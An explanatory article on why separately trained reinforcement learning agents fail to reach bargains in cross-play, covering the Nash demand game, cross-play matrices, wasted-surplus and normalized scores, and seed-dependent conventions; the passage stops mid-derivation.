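# Cross-play bargaining failure between separately trained reinforcement learning agents

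## Bargaining problems and agents trained by self-play

Reinforcement learning agents that learn to divide gains with a training partner usually reach efficient agreements with that partner. When paired with agents from another training run, they can fail to agree at all, which leaves both sides worse off. In a 2021 working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues measured this loss in a simple repeated game. Partners from the same run earned an average of 2.69 and 1.34 points a round, while partners from different runs earned 1.30 and 0.70, about half as much.

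### Policies, self-play and equilibrium

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes something about its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight than earlier ones. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of play. One complete execution of the algorithm is called a training run, and it begins from a random starting point called its seed.

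Self-play is the common way to train two agents that have to deal with each other. Both policies learn in the same run, each against the other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains how this differs from training against a partner whose policy is fixed. With a fixed partner, the learner faces a single-agent problem with a best solution, which standard methods will find. In self-play, the partner is also learning, so the problem changes while the learner is solving it. The two policies may settle on any of several outcomes, and the random seed can determine which.

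*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of policies where no agent can raise its expected return by changing its own policy while the other agents keep theirs. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the agents, so outcomes are also judged by Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

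In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the players receive if they reach no agreement, and the surplus is what they can gain beyond those payoffs by agreeing.

### The Nash demand game

John Nash gave bargaining its standard formal treatment. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) modelled negotiation as a non-cooperative game, in which each player chooses its own move. He published a paper under the same title in *Econometrica* (Nash, 1953). The simplest game in this tradition is the Nash demand game, in which two players each name a share of a pie without seeing the other's demand. If the two demands fit within the pie, each player receives the share it named. Otherwise, both receive nothing.

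Suppose the pie is worth 10 and the players demand 6 and 4. If the first player raises its demand to 7, the total is 11 and it gets nothing. If it lowers its demand to 5, it gets 5 where it could have had 6. The second player is in the same position, so neither can gain by moving alone, and 6 and 4 form an equilibrium. But nothing in the argument depended on the numbers 6 and 4. It works for any two demands that add up to exactly 10, including 9 and 1, and so every exact division of the pie is an equilibrium. (There is a wasteful one as well, in which both players demand the whole pie. Neither can do better by asking for less, because the other's demand leaves nothing over.)

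Wagner, writing on how learning and evolution settle bargaining games, observes that models of bargaining almost always have infinitely many equilibria, and that there is no immediate reason to expect a learning process to select the fair one. Making the choices discrete doesn't help much. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a game called the Bargaining Table, in which two players simultaneously assign each of several disks either to themselves or to the other player. If they agree about a disk, its new owner receives its value; if they disagree, each player loses a fifth of that value. The paper notes that every assignment without a contested disk is an equilibrium, so a game with *k* disks has 2 to the power *k* of them, or 1,024 for ten disks.

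Two training runs can settle on different divisions of a pie of 10. In run one, the first player learns to demand 6 and the second 4; in run two, the first learns to demand 4 and the second 6. Each pair divides the whole pie. If the first player from run one meets the second player from run two, both demand 6 and get nothing. If the first player from run two meets the second player from run one, both demand 4, which leaves 2 unclaimed. These failures occur even though each of the four policies is a best reply to the partner it trained with.

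This concern extends beyond bargaining. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a common concern about self-play in general is that independently trained agents may adopt conventions specific to their seed and then fail with a new partner, though this does not happen in every task.

### Coordination, social dilemmas and bargaining

A game with two moves per player is enough to distinguish bargaining from related problems. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. The asymmetric version matters most here. Each cell of the table lists the first player's payoff first.

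| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting at B and meeting at S are both equilibria, since a player who switches alone gets 0. Both are also Pareto-optimal. Moving from B to S lowers the first player's payoff by 2 and raises the second player's by 1. The disagreement point is (0, 0), the payoffs when the players go to different concerts.

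*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences. A principal is the person or organisation that trains an agent and deploys it to act on its behalf.

| Kind of game | Example payoffs | Outcomes worth reaching | How play goes wrong |
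|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | Both A or both B: 1, 1. Otherwise 0, 0 | Several, equally good for both | The players pick different ones |
| Social dilemma (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Both cooperate: 3, 3. Both defect: 1, 1. One defects: 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | One obvious candidate, mutual cooperation | Each player gains by defecting |
| Bargaining problem (asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky) | Both B: 4, 1. Both S: 2, 2. Otherwise 0, 0 | Several, which the players rank differently | The players pursue different ones |

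In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The obstacle to cooperation is the temptation to defect. Both players know what counts as cooperating, so two principals who each want a cooperative agent can build compatible ones without communicating.

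In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, neither player gains from a mismatch, so a failure to agree cannot be explained by one player cheating the other. Two well-meaning principals can still produce agents that earn nothing together. Pure coordination carries the same risk, but there the principals are indifferent between the good outcomes, so any device that gets the agents to the same one will satisfy everybody. In a bargaining problem, the principals prefer different outcomes, so they can also disagree about which device to use.

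The working draft argues that research on cooperation between learning agents hid bargaining failures because it concentrated on social dilemmas and rarely paired agents from different training runs. This is persuasive for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the one obvious cooperative outcome gives separately trained agents little to disagree about. But social dilemmas and bargaining problems can overlap. Stastny and colleagues also built a grid game in which the players face both a temptation to defect and a dispute over how to share the gains.

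### What repetition adds

In most of the relevant experiments, agents play the same game for many rounds, with policies that respond to what has happened so far. This changes the set of equilibria because agents can reward and punish each other for earlier moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round, but it can be sustained when the game is repeated. Garrido-Merchán calculates that if two players each cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever, their cooperation is self-enforcing as long as each values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

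If the players are patient enough and some technical conditions hold, the folk theorem guarantees that a repeated game has an equilibrium for every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than its partner could hold it down to. A game with a few equilibria when played once can therefore have a continuum of them when it is repeated.

In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, the most natural new equilibrium is taking turns, B in one round and S in the next, which averages 3 for the first player and 1.5 for the second in the asymmetric version. Always B and always S remain equilibria, as do many uneven rotations. An agent that sustains one of these arrangements by threatening to punish deviations may well punish a partner who is faithfully following another.

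In this game, the first player can guarantee itself an average of 4/3, about 1.33, by choosing B with probability 1/3, whatever its partner does. The second player can guarantee itself 2/3, about 0.67, by choosing B with probability 2/3. In the working draft's experiment, agents from different runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70, about what they would have earned if each had randomized independently with these probabilities.

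### Why symmetry helps

Players in a game with many equilibria need some way of settling on one. They can use a focal point, which *Game Theory and Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes as an outcome or action that is likely to stand out to them. The entry notes that the economist Thomas Schelling showed focal points to be particularly important in such games.

In symmetric games, a shared coin flip is a good candidate for a solution. If the payoffs of Bach or Stravinsky are changed to (3, 2) for meeting at B and (2, 3) for meeting at S, the two players' positions become mirror images. A fair coin that both can see, with heads for B and tails for S, gives each an expected 2.5. No arrangement has a higher total, and neither player has a complaint that the other could not make with equal force. Garrido-Merchán points out that for software, sharing a coin means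 that both policies read the same random seed while they play, and agents from unrelated developers will not have one unless somebody arranges it.

Symmetry gives a game a fair answer that reasonable principals could all accept if they thought about it, but a learning algorithm will not necessarily find that answer. Stastny and colleagues note that LOLA, in which each learner takes account of how its own updates will affect its partner's learning, would also run into coordination failure in the symmetric game if applied without modification.

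The asymmetric game may lack even that. Choosing between B and S with a shared fair coin now gives the players expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. The total, 4.5, is lower than the 5 from always choosing B, and the worse-off player gets less than the 2 it would get from always choosing S. A principal who wants the largest total will favour B, one who cares most about the worse-off player will favour S, and the coin is a third proposal that some will defend. Welfare functions, the formulas that rank outcomes for a group, formalise these positions.

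### A policy as a commitment

The working draft opens with an example from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A buyer and a seller are negotiating the price of a house. The buyer is an agent whose directors have authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more" and cannot meet again for several months. If the buyer can convince the seller of this, the buyer wins, because the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale. But if the seller has made a similar commitment to $19,000, the sale falls through, even if both sides would have preferred some price in between to no deal.

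Stastny and colleagues liken principals who develop machine learning systems to bargainers. Training a policy implicitly commits it to some trade-off between its principal's goals and the other side's before the parties meet. If the policy has no response to a partner committed to a different trade-off, it cannot get new instructions from its principal.

The comparison is good but inexact in two ways. First, Schelling's buyer profits from being unable to move because the seller knows about it in time to give way. In the working draft's setting, the principals deploy their policies simultaneously and without communication, so neither commitment can influence the other and only the risk of a clash remains. Second, the board chose its limit in order to pay less, whereas a policy's commitment may simply result from a random seed and may be generous. The agents in the demand game above that had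 learned to ask for 4 out of 10 were also committed, and they left a fifth of the pie unclaimed.

Agents that keep learning during play can overcome bargaining failure. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) simulated repeated demand games between players who could not see each other's demands. When both players optimised but did not learn about their opponent, their success rate averaged 76.58 per cent across the settings tested. Learning the opponent's behaviour from observed play raised profits, and it raised success rates even when the players had little built-in willingness to negotiate. A policy that stops learning at deployment cannot adapt in this way, and has only the responses it had reason to learn with its training partner.

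An agent's training score does not show how much worse it will do with partners from other training runs. In Garrido-Merchán's example from a game of pure conflict, an agent earns 6.71 against one fixed opponent, although the most it could guarantee against an opponent playing its best is 4.74. The surplus came from the opponent's weakness, so the score depends on both players. Similarly, a perfect record of agreement in self-play shows only that the two policies suit each other. Finding out how either would act with an unfamiliar partner requires testing it in cross-play.

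## The cross-play matrix and the share of surplus wasted

In a two-player game, each training run produces two policies, one for each seat. In self-play, these two policies play each other. Cross-play pairs the first-seat policy from one run with the second-seat policy from another, without further training. J(i, j) is the average result when run i fills the first seat and run j the second, so J(i, i) is a self-play result and J(i, j) with i ≠ j is a cross-play result. In cross-play, the policies can still react to each other's moves within a game, but only in ways they learned with their training partners.

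### Other-Play and the origin of the test

The term "cross-play" comes from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner at the first meeting, when the two could not agree on a strategy beforehand. The paper studies it for agents that always receive the same reward.

In the simplest example, two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for matching on any of nine levers and 0.9 for matching on the tenth. A self-play run settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its own partner. But the choice among the nine is arbitrary, so agents from two different runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do far better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out.

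Other-Play is a training method that finds this lever. It starts from a list of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. In every training episode, it relabels the game at random, separately for each agent. An agent then can't predict which of the nine its partner will choose, so the 0.9 lever gives the highest expected reward.

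Hu and colleagues then tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share a score of up to 25. The symmetries come from the card colours, which are interchangeable. For each training method, they trained 12 models, using four network designs with three seeds each, and paired every model with every other. A standard self-play method scored 23.97 with its training partners and 2.52 in cross-play. Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and barely changed the score with training partners, which was 23.93. When the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable, the cross-play score reached 22.07.

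They used cross-play because it is much cheaper than recruiting people, and agents that cannot coordinate with other runs of their own training method are unlikely to coordinate with people. In a small trial that supported this, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built a cross-play matrix before it had that name, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained several copies of the same experiment that differed only in the random seed, then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run and tabulated the results. In a laser tag game, agents from different runs earned 34.2 per cent less in total than agents trained together on the smallest map, and 71.7 per cent less on the largest. In an apple-gathering game,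 where the agents had no need to coordinate, the loss was 0.3 per cent, so a change of partner does little harm unless success depends on what the partner does.

In a bargaining problem, the players receive different payoffs, so each cross-play result is a pair of numbers. Other-Play also has fewer symmetries to use. Demands for 6 and 4 give different payoffs, so no relabelling of one player's demands leaves the game unchanged. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that choosing among equilibria becomes harder when the players prefer different ones. They also prove that Other-Play can fail even when the players' interests are identical, because several incompatible policies may be equally good by its standard. They suggest that this may explain the remaining gap of about 8 points between self-play and cross-play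 in Hanabi.

### Building the matrix

To build a cross-play matrix, a tester trains several runs, freezes their policies, and pairs each run in the first seat with every run in the second, including itself. The tester plays enough games for each pairing to average out luck, then enters the mean payoffs in that pairing's cell. Hu and colleagues played 10,000 games for each cell of their 12-by-12 matrix. With n runs, the matrix has n self-play cells on the diagonal and n(n − 1) cross-play cells off it.

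The demand game from the previous section, with 10 units to divide, gives a matrix small enough to fill in by hand. Suppose three training runs have settled on different demands. Run A demands 5 in either seat, run B demands 6 in the first seat and 4 in the second, and run C demands 4 in the first seat and 6 in the second. Each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

| | A second (demands 5) | B second (demands 4) | C second (demands 6) |
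|---|---|---|---|
| A first (demands 5) | 5, 5 | 5, 4; 1 unclaimed | 0, 0; breakdown |
| B first (demands 6) | 0, 0; breakdown | 6, 4 | 0, 0; breakdown |
| C first (demands 4) | 4, 5; 1 unclaimed | 4, 4; 2 unclaimed | 4, 6 |

In all three diagonal cells, the agents divide the full 10 units, so a tester who looked only at self-play would conclude that all three negotiate perfectly. Off the diagonal, three of the six pairings fail to reach a deal, and the other three waste part of the surplus.

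The table also shows why both seatings need testing. When A goes first and B second, they share 9 units. When they swap seats, their demands add up to 11 and they get nothing. Run B has in effect produced a greedy policy for the first seat and a modest one for the second, so the result depends on B's seat. The three pairings above the diagonal waste 21 of the 30 available units, or 70 per cent, while the three below it waste 13 of 30, or 43 per cent. If only one of these sets were played, the measured waste for the same three runs would depend on an arbitrary choice of seating.

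*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compared agents of different levels over 35,000 games, covering all 25 combinations of five seeds on each side for every pair of levels tested. The lower level always held the first seat, so the measured differences between levels cannot be separated from differences between seats. Even in self-play at the highest level, with the same kind of agent on both sides, the study's measure was 22.0 percentage points for one seat and 20.6 for the other.

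A common remedy is to average the scores from both seatings, which makes the cross-play score of two runs ½[J(1, 2) + J(2, 1)]. For A and B that gives 4.5 units. The average removes the bias, but it poorly describes a pair that shares 9 units in one seating and nothing in the other, so a bargaining study should keep both cells.

### The wasted-surplus rate

The wasted-surplus rate converts each cell into a share of what the players could have had:

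wasted-surplus rate = 1 − (realised gain ÷ attainable gain)

Both gains are measured from the disagreement point. In the demand game disagreement pays nothing, so the realised gain is the sum of the two payoffs, and the attainable gain is 10. The pairing of A first with B second wastes 10 per cent of the attainable gain, C first with B second wastes 20 per cent, and each breakdown wastes 100 per cent.

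Over the six off-diagonal cells, the players gained 26 of a possible 60 units and wasted the other 34, or 57 per cent. Breakdowns account for 30 of the wasted units, and the other 4 went unclaimed. Reporting the two parts separately is useful because they have opposite causes. Breakdowns happen when the two sides together ask for too much, and surplus goes unclaimed when they ask for too little. An agent that lowered its demands would cause fewer breakdowns but leave more surplus unclaimed.

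This measure has no standard name or formula. Lanctot and colleagues used an "average proportional loss", the diagonal average minus the off-diagonal average, divided by the diagonal average. In the example it also comes to 57 per cent, but only because every run divides the whole pie in self-play. If the runs had earned 6 units with their own partners and 4 with strangers, their proportional loss would be 33 per cent, while the wasted-surplus rate in cross-play would be 60 per cent. Proportional loss measures only the drop in earnings when agents are paired with strangers, whereas the wasted-surplus rate also counts what they would have lost with their own partners.

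Other researchers report the difference between self-play and cross-play scores, which is easy to interpret within one game but hard to compare across games. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin divide the score by the best that any agent could achieve with that particular partner. An agent therefore gets the maximum score for following a partner to a poor outcome if the partner can do nothing else. This is a sensible way to grade the agent, but it does not show how much the pair lost.

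### Two other tests of an agent

Cross-play differs from testing an agent against an opponent that plays a best response to it, a test used heavily in poker research. Lanctot and colleagues used a version called NashConv, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching to its best response while the other keeps its policy fixed. A score of zero means the policies form an equilibrium.

A, B and C all pass this test with a NashConv of zero, because each one's pair of demands is an equilibrium, but they waste more than half of the surplus when they play each other. Testing them against a best-responding opponent would not reveal the breakdown either. If B demands 6, that opponent asks for 4 and they reach a deal. They succeed only because the opponent adapts to B, which an agent from another training run has no reason to do.

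Which training run an opponent came from matters much less in two-player zero-sum games. Treutlein and colleagues note that all optimal policies in those games are interchangeable, so an agent that plays one loses nothing when its opponent has learned another. That is why self-play could produce superhuman players of chess, Go and poker.

Ad hoc teamwork aims to train an agent that can join an unfamiliar team, usually by learning about its new teammates while playing with them. Treutlein and colleagues describe it as finding a best response to a distribution of possible teammates, and those teammates may be bad at working with strangers. Zero-shot coordination instead assumes that all the agents were trained to work with strangers.

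The demand game shows how much the two can differ. Suppose an agent in the first seat expects to meet A, B or C with equal probability, and so to face a demand of 5, 4 or 6. Asking for 6 succeeds one time in three and earns an average of 2. Asking for 5 succeeds two times in three and earns 3.33. Asking for 4 always succeeds and earns 4, so 4 is the best response. The same calculation holds for the second seat, so if both sides prepare this way, both ask for 4 and a fifth of the pie goes unclaimed. Cross-play doesn't train agents, but it can measure the result of any of these training methods, including this one.

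### Blocks and conventions

In a larger matrix, the pattern of high and low cells can show which runs have learned the same convention. Suppose a fourth run, D, also settles on demands of 6 and 4. It reaches perfect agreement with B in both seatings and plays against A and C exactly as B does. If the tester lists B and D next to each other, four full cells form a square block, surrounded by breakdowns and partial agreements.

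*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) uses two methods to find such blocks automatically. The first uses a clustering algorithm to group policies with similar rows, because policies that get similar results with the same partners probably follow the same convention. The second looks for a short list of conventions, and each policy's degree of membership in them, that together approximately reproduce the whole matrix. Both methods require the user to specify the number of conventions in advance.

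In an earlier version for a workshop in May 2026, Sriraman and colleagues gave a stricter definition. Two policies share a convention if their joint score is at most a small margin below the lower of their two self-play scores. They belong to different conventions if the shortfall is at least some larger margin. This definition gives odd results in the demand game if only one seating counts. With C first and A second, the pair falls 1 unit short of their self-play score and might seem to share a convention, but in the opposite seating they fall 10 short.

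The ConventionPlay training method first trains a population of agents that each follow one fixed convention, and sorts them into such blocks. It then trains a second group of agents that can each adapt to some of the conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both groups, so it has to find out whether its partner can switch to a better convention. When conventions differed in value, this agent scored 10 to 50 per cent higher with adaptable partners than rival methods did, and up to 5 per cent lower with fixed ones because it spent time probing. In a repeated matching game, it tried alternatives for three to six steps before adopting a fixed partner's convention, while most of the other agents did so within three.

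All of these experiments used agents with identical interests, and the methods for finding blocks rely on this. Sriraman and colleagues assume that two policies get the same result whichever goes first, so the matrix's rows and columns contain the same information. They acknowledge that their second method can fail in tasks where the players must take different roles, and that compatibility need not be transitive, because one policy may work with two others that do not work with each other.

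Both difficulties arise in bargaining. In the three-run matrix, C's row has total payoffs of 9, 8 and 10, so as first player it can reach a deal with any partner. Its column has 0, 0 and 10, so as second player it reaches a deal only with itself. C's first-player policy works with every partner because it demands little, not because it shares their convention. A tester looking for conventions in a bargaining matrix should therefore compare rows with rows and columns with columns, and be wary of treating uniformly high payoffs across a row as evidence of a shared convention.

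The blocks also affect the overall average. Adding D to the example lowers the off-diagonal waste from 57 per cent to 47.5 per cent, although no agent bargains any better. The figure falls because two of the twelve pairings are now between agents that follow the same convention. An average over training runs weights each convention by how often training finds it. Sriraman and colleagues showed how uneven these weights can be with a matching game in which four equally valuable conventions allowed one, two or six compatible actions. Self-play usually found the largest convention and rarely found the smallest ones. Other developers may train their agents very differently, in which case the average from one laboratory's seeds would not predict how those agents perform together.

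### Scoring without choosing a norm

In the demand game, the attainable gain is clearly 10. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, meeting at B gives a total of 5 and meeting at S gives 4, and both outcomes are Pareto-optimal. If attainable gain means the highest total, a pair that always meets at S is counted as wasting 20 per cent of the surplus, but this figure only reflects a difference between two ideas of what the players should aim for.

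Stastny and colleagues wanted to measure failures of cooperation without taking sides on this. Their NormalizedScore starts from a set W of welfare functions. For a pair of policies π and a disagreement outcome d, it is

NormalizedScore(π) = the largest value, over all w in W, of [w(π) − w(d)] ÷ [best attainable w − w(d)]

Each welfare function in W assigns the pair's outcome a score, scaled so that disagreement scores 0 and the best outcome under that function scores 1. The pair receives the highest of these scores, so it gets 1 for any outcome that is optimal under at least one function in W, and it scores lower only to the extent that the outcome falls short under all of them.

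The following table shows this for four ways of playing the repeated game and three welfare functions: the sum of the payoffs, the smaller payoff, and the product of the payoffs (Nash welfare).

| Way of playing | Average payoffs | Sum (best 5) | Smaller payoff (best 2) | Product (best 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 4, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Always S | 2, 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Taking turns | 3, 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
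| Each player randomizing alone | 1.33, 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

With the sum and the smaller payoff in the set, always B and always S both score 1, as intended. Taking turns scores 0.90, but adding the product to the set raises that score to 1 without any change in what the agents do. Enlarging the set can never lower a score and will often raise one, so a large enough set could make a fairly poor outcome look good. The evaluator therefore still has to choose between norms when deciding which functions to include.

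Stastny and colleagues built their set of welfare functions from those that appeared in their own experiments. For agents trained to maximise an explicit welfare function in this game, the set contained the sum of payoffs and a function that penalises inequality. This is reasonable, since an outcome that one of the principals was aiming for hardly counts as a failure of cooperation. But scores from studies with different sets are not comparable. The function used for scoring can also change from cell to cell, so an average over the matrix may combine pairs scored by the sum with pairs scored by the worse-off player's payoff.

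In the last row of the table, two players who randomize independently, with the probabilities that guarantee each its minimum, still score 0.40 because they sometimes meet by luck. A cross-play score of 0.40 in this game is therefore what agents would get without coordinating, and it should not be read as 40 per cent success at bargaining.

### How the numbers can mislead

Even a simple total depends on the units of measurement. Suppose we record the second player's payoffs on a scale that triples every number. Meeting at B now pays 4 and 3, and meeting at S pays 2 and 6. The game is the same, but S now has the highest total instead of B. Stastny and colleagues list this sensitivity to scale as a property of both the sum and the smaller payoff. Rescaling doesn't change how the product of the payoffs ranks outcomes. Adding payoffs is harmless when they are shares of the same money, but when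 they are points in two principals' private scoring systems, a wasted-surplus rate based on totals needs some argument for why a point on one side is worth a point on the other.

An average can also hide how much the pairings differ. The mean waste in the three-run example is 57 per cent, but the six pairings wasted 10, 10, 20, 100, 100 and 100 per cent. For a principal who will send an agent into one important negotiation, the even chance of total failure matters more than the mean. A study should report the breakdown rate alongside the mean, and preferably the whole matrix. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) observed in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several separate values, and concluded that testers need enough seeds to catch all the clusters.

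A cross-play matrix contains less evidence than the same number of independent results would, because its cells share runs. Twelve runs give 132 off-diagonal cells, but each run appears in 22 of them, so one odd run can affect a sixth of the data. When Hu and colleagues dropped the worst model from each matrix, the cross-play average for basic Other-Play rose from 15.32 to 18.28. Wolski and colleagues had the same problem when three of the eight seeds in one of their implementations were noticeably weaker than the rest. If every seed plays every other, 18 of the 28 pairs include at least one of those three.

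Treating the cells as independent observations therefore makes the margin of error look smaller than it is. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* cautions that its intervals may be too narrow because its 25 combinations reuse the same five seeds on each side. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) worked out a correct estimate in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. In the version Wolski and colleagues adopted, each seed is paired with only one other seed of its implementation, so eight training runs yield only four independent pairings. Forkel and colleagues used the simpler method for their main Hanabi results, partly because a single run took 40 to 100 hours or more, depending on the number of players.

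The result also depends on which runs a study leaves out. Filtering on self-play scores is reasonable. If an agent has not learned the game, its failure with a stranger is no evidence about conventions, and a sensible developer would not deploy it. But a real developer could not filter on cross-play scores, because they cannot know that their agent is the one to discard if it has never met the other side's agent. Hu and colleagues report figures with and without their worst model. The figures without it show how much depends on one run, but the full average is the better estimate of what would happen between strangers.

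Researchers can cause cross-play failure by choosing training settings that maximize self-play scores. Many algorithms include an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent during training for keeping its choices somewhat random. Forkel and colleagues varied the size of this bonus in Hanabi. With a bonus of 0.01, two-player agents scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With 0.05, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. In the four-player game, agents scored 24.59 and 0.31 with the smaller bonus, and 24.34 and 24.10 with the larger one. Choosing by self-play score would have favored the smaller bonus in both games for a gain of at most a quarter of a point, although agents trained with it lost more than a third of their score in two-player cross-play and nearly all of it in four-player cross-play.

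So a poor cross-play score may reflect careless tuning more than difficulty in the game. But if researchers try many settings and report the best cross-play result, that result will be partly luck. Forkel and colleagues avoided this by training fresh seeds after choosing the larger bonus. Raising the bonus worked less well in the Yokai Learning Environment, a newer cooperative benchmark, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was too large for the agents to learn effectively. The theory from Forkel and colleagues also covers only games with a shared reward, so it does not settle how agents with conflicting interests would divide a surplus.

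### Whether changing the seed is enough

Most cross-play studies run the same code several times and change only the seed. Real developers, even if they agreed on a training method, would write their own code and make their own decisions about the many details that a description of the method leaves open. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether these differences matter, using Other-Play in Yokai.

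Wolski and colleagues built 22 implementations and trained eight seeds of each, for 176 policies. The implementations differed in the type and depth of their neural networks, the size of the entropy bonus, how they set starting weights, how they discounted later rewards, and several details of the learning algorithm. They discarded the half of the implementations that scored below 5 in self-play. They then compared cross-play between seeds of the same implementation with cross-play between different implementations, playing each pair in both seatings.

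The two averages were almost the same, at 4.89 within implementations (95 per cent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across them (4.75 to 4.94). These figures are consistent with a difference of around 0.3 points in either direction, which leaves room for a modest penalty for unfamiliar code but not for a collapse like the one Hu and colleagues saw between self-play agents. For this method and this game, changing only the seed was a fair substitute for the more demanding test across implementations.

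How far the result carries over is less clear. Wolski and colleagues note that they tested one environment, one underlying learning algorithm and one method of zero-shot coordination. That method is designed to remove arbitrary conventions, so its agents had less to disagree about than ordinary self-play agents would. One team also wrote all 22 versions, which are probably more alike than versions written by 22 companies would be. Forkel and colleagues found that the entropy bonus does matter in Hanabi. Agents trained with different bonuses were almost perfectly compatible only when both bonuses were high and close together.

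Yokai differs most from bargaining in that all of its agents pursued the same score. Companies that train negotiating agents may also choose different objectives, because they disagree about what is fair. Changing the seed or reimplementing the same method does not change the objective. Stastny and colleagues therefore reported cross-play separately for agents trained on the same welfare function and agents trained on different ones. The loss was mild in the first case and severe in the second. A matrix built from seeds alone can detect clashes between arbitrary conventions, but it will miss those caused by different objectives.

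## Arbitrary conventions that differ from one training run to the next

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce agents that fail to agree with each other. The seed sets the policies' starting values and the random moves they try during training. A simplified version of the demand game shows how a small chance difference at the start can become a fixed convention.

### How two learners settle on a division

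Suppose the pie is worth 10 and each player can demand only 4 or 6. If one demands 6 and the other 4, they use up the whole pie. If both demand 4, 2 is left unclaimed, and if both demand 6, neither gets anything. At the start of training, the random seed happens to give the first player a 50 per cent chance of demanding 6 and the second a 45 per cent chance.

Asking for 4 always earns 4. Asking for 6 earns something only when the partner asks for 4, so it earns the first player 6 × 0.55 = 3.3 on average and the second player 6 × 0.50 = 3.0. Both averages are below 4, so the learning algorithm makes both players ask for 6 less often. The second player loses more by asking for 6, so its probability of doing so falls faster.

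A player does better by demanding 6 when its partner demands 6 less than a third of the time. The second player's probability of demanding 6 drops below a third first. The first player then earns more by demanding 6, so the algorithm stops lowering that player's probability of doing so and starts raising it. This makes 6 an even worse choice for the second player, which demands it less often, and that makes 6 a better choice for the first. The first player ends up demanding 6 and the second 4.

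If the two starting probabilities had been swapped, the same steps would have led to 4 and 6. When the updates follow expected rewards exactly, any initial lead, however small, determines the result. Real learners estimate rewards from a limited number of games, so a lucky streak early in training can overturn that lead and determine the result instead.

The reward rules out some outcomes. Two demands of 4 cannot last, because either player could gain by asking for 6. But the reward does not favor 6 and 4 over 4 and 6, since both pay out the full 10 and differ only in which player gets 6. The first player would earn more from 6 and 4, but the algorithm adjusts each policy to what the partner is currently doing, rather than comparing final outcomes and picking the best one for its agent. Against a partner that always demands 6, the best demand is 4.

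Once a pair has settled on a convention, neither player can gain by changing its demand alone, so both would have to change together to reach a different one. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) identifies this joint exploration as the critical mechanism by which groups of trial-and-error learners form new conventions. Exploration usually declines during training, so a pair's best chance of finding a different convention comes early.

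### Seats and unequal shares

The learners in this example are identical and the game is symmetric, yet one ends up with 50% more than the other. This can happen because each learner knows which seat it occupies. A single policy that played both seats without knowing which it was in would make the same demand in each, and 5 is the largest demand that both players can make and still reach a deal. If the policy also sees a seat label, it can learn to demand 6 if first and 4 if second. Any label that tells the two players apart is enough, even if it carries no advantage or meaning.

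Over many runs, the first seat gets the larger share about as often as the smaller one, so each seat averages 5. A tester who saw only these averages might conclude that the agents had learned to share equally, even though the split was unequal in every run.

Identical learners also do not start taking turns just because it would be fair. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had agents compete repeatedly for a prize that only one of them could win in full. The agents used Q-learning, a basic method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. Conventional measures of how evenly they shared the rewards often exceeded 0.9 out of 1, but the trained agents took turns less regularly than agents moving at random. On the most sensitive measure of turn-taking, agents without a memory of earlier episodes scored 20 per cent below the random level in pairs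 and 92 per cent below it in groups of ten.

### Why half of the pairings break down

In the full demand game, a run can settle on any division of the 10 units. If a run's first-seat policy demands *x*, its second-seat policy demands 10 − *x*. Suppose two runs have values *x*₁ and *x*₂, with *x*₁ > *x*₂.

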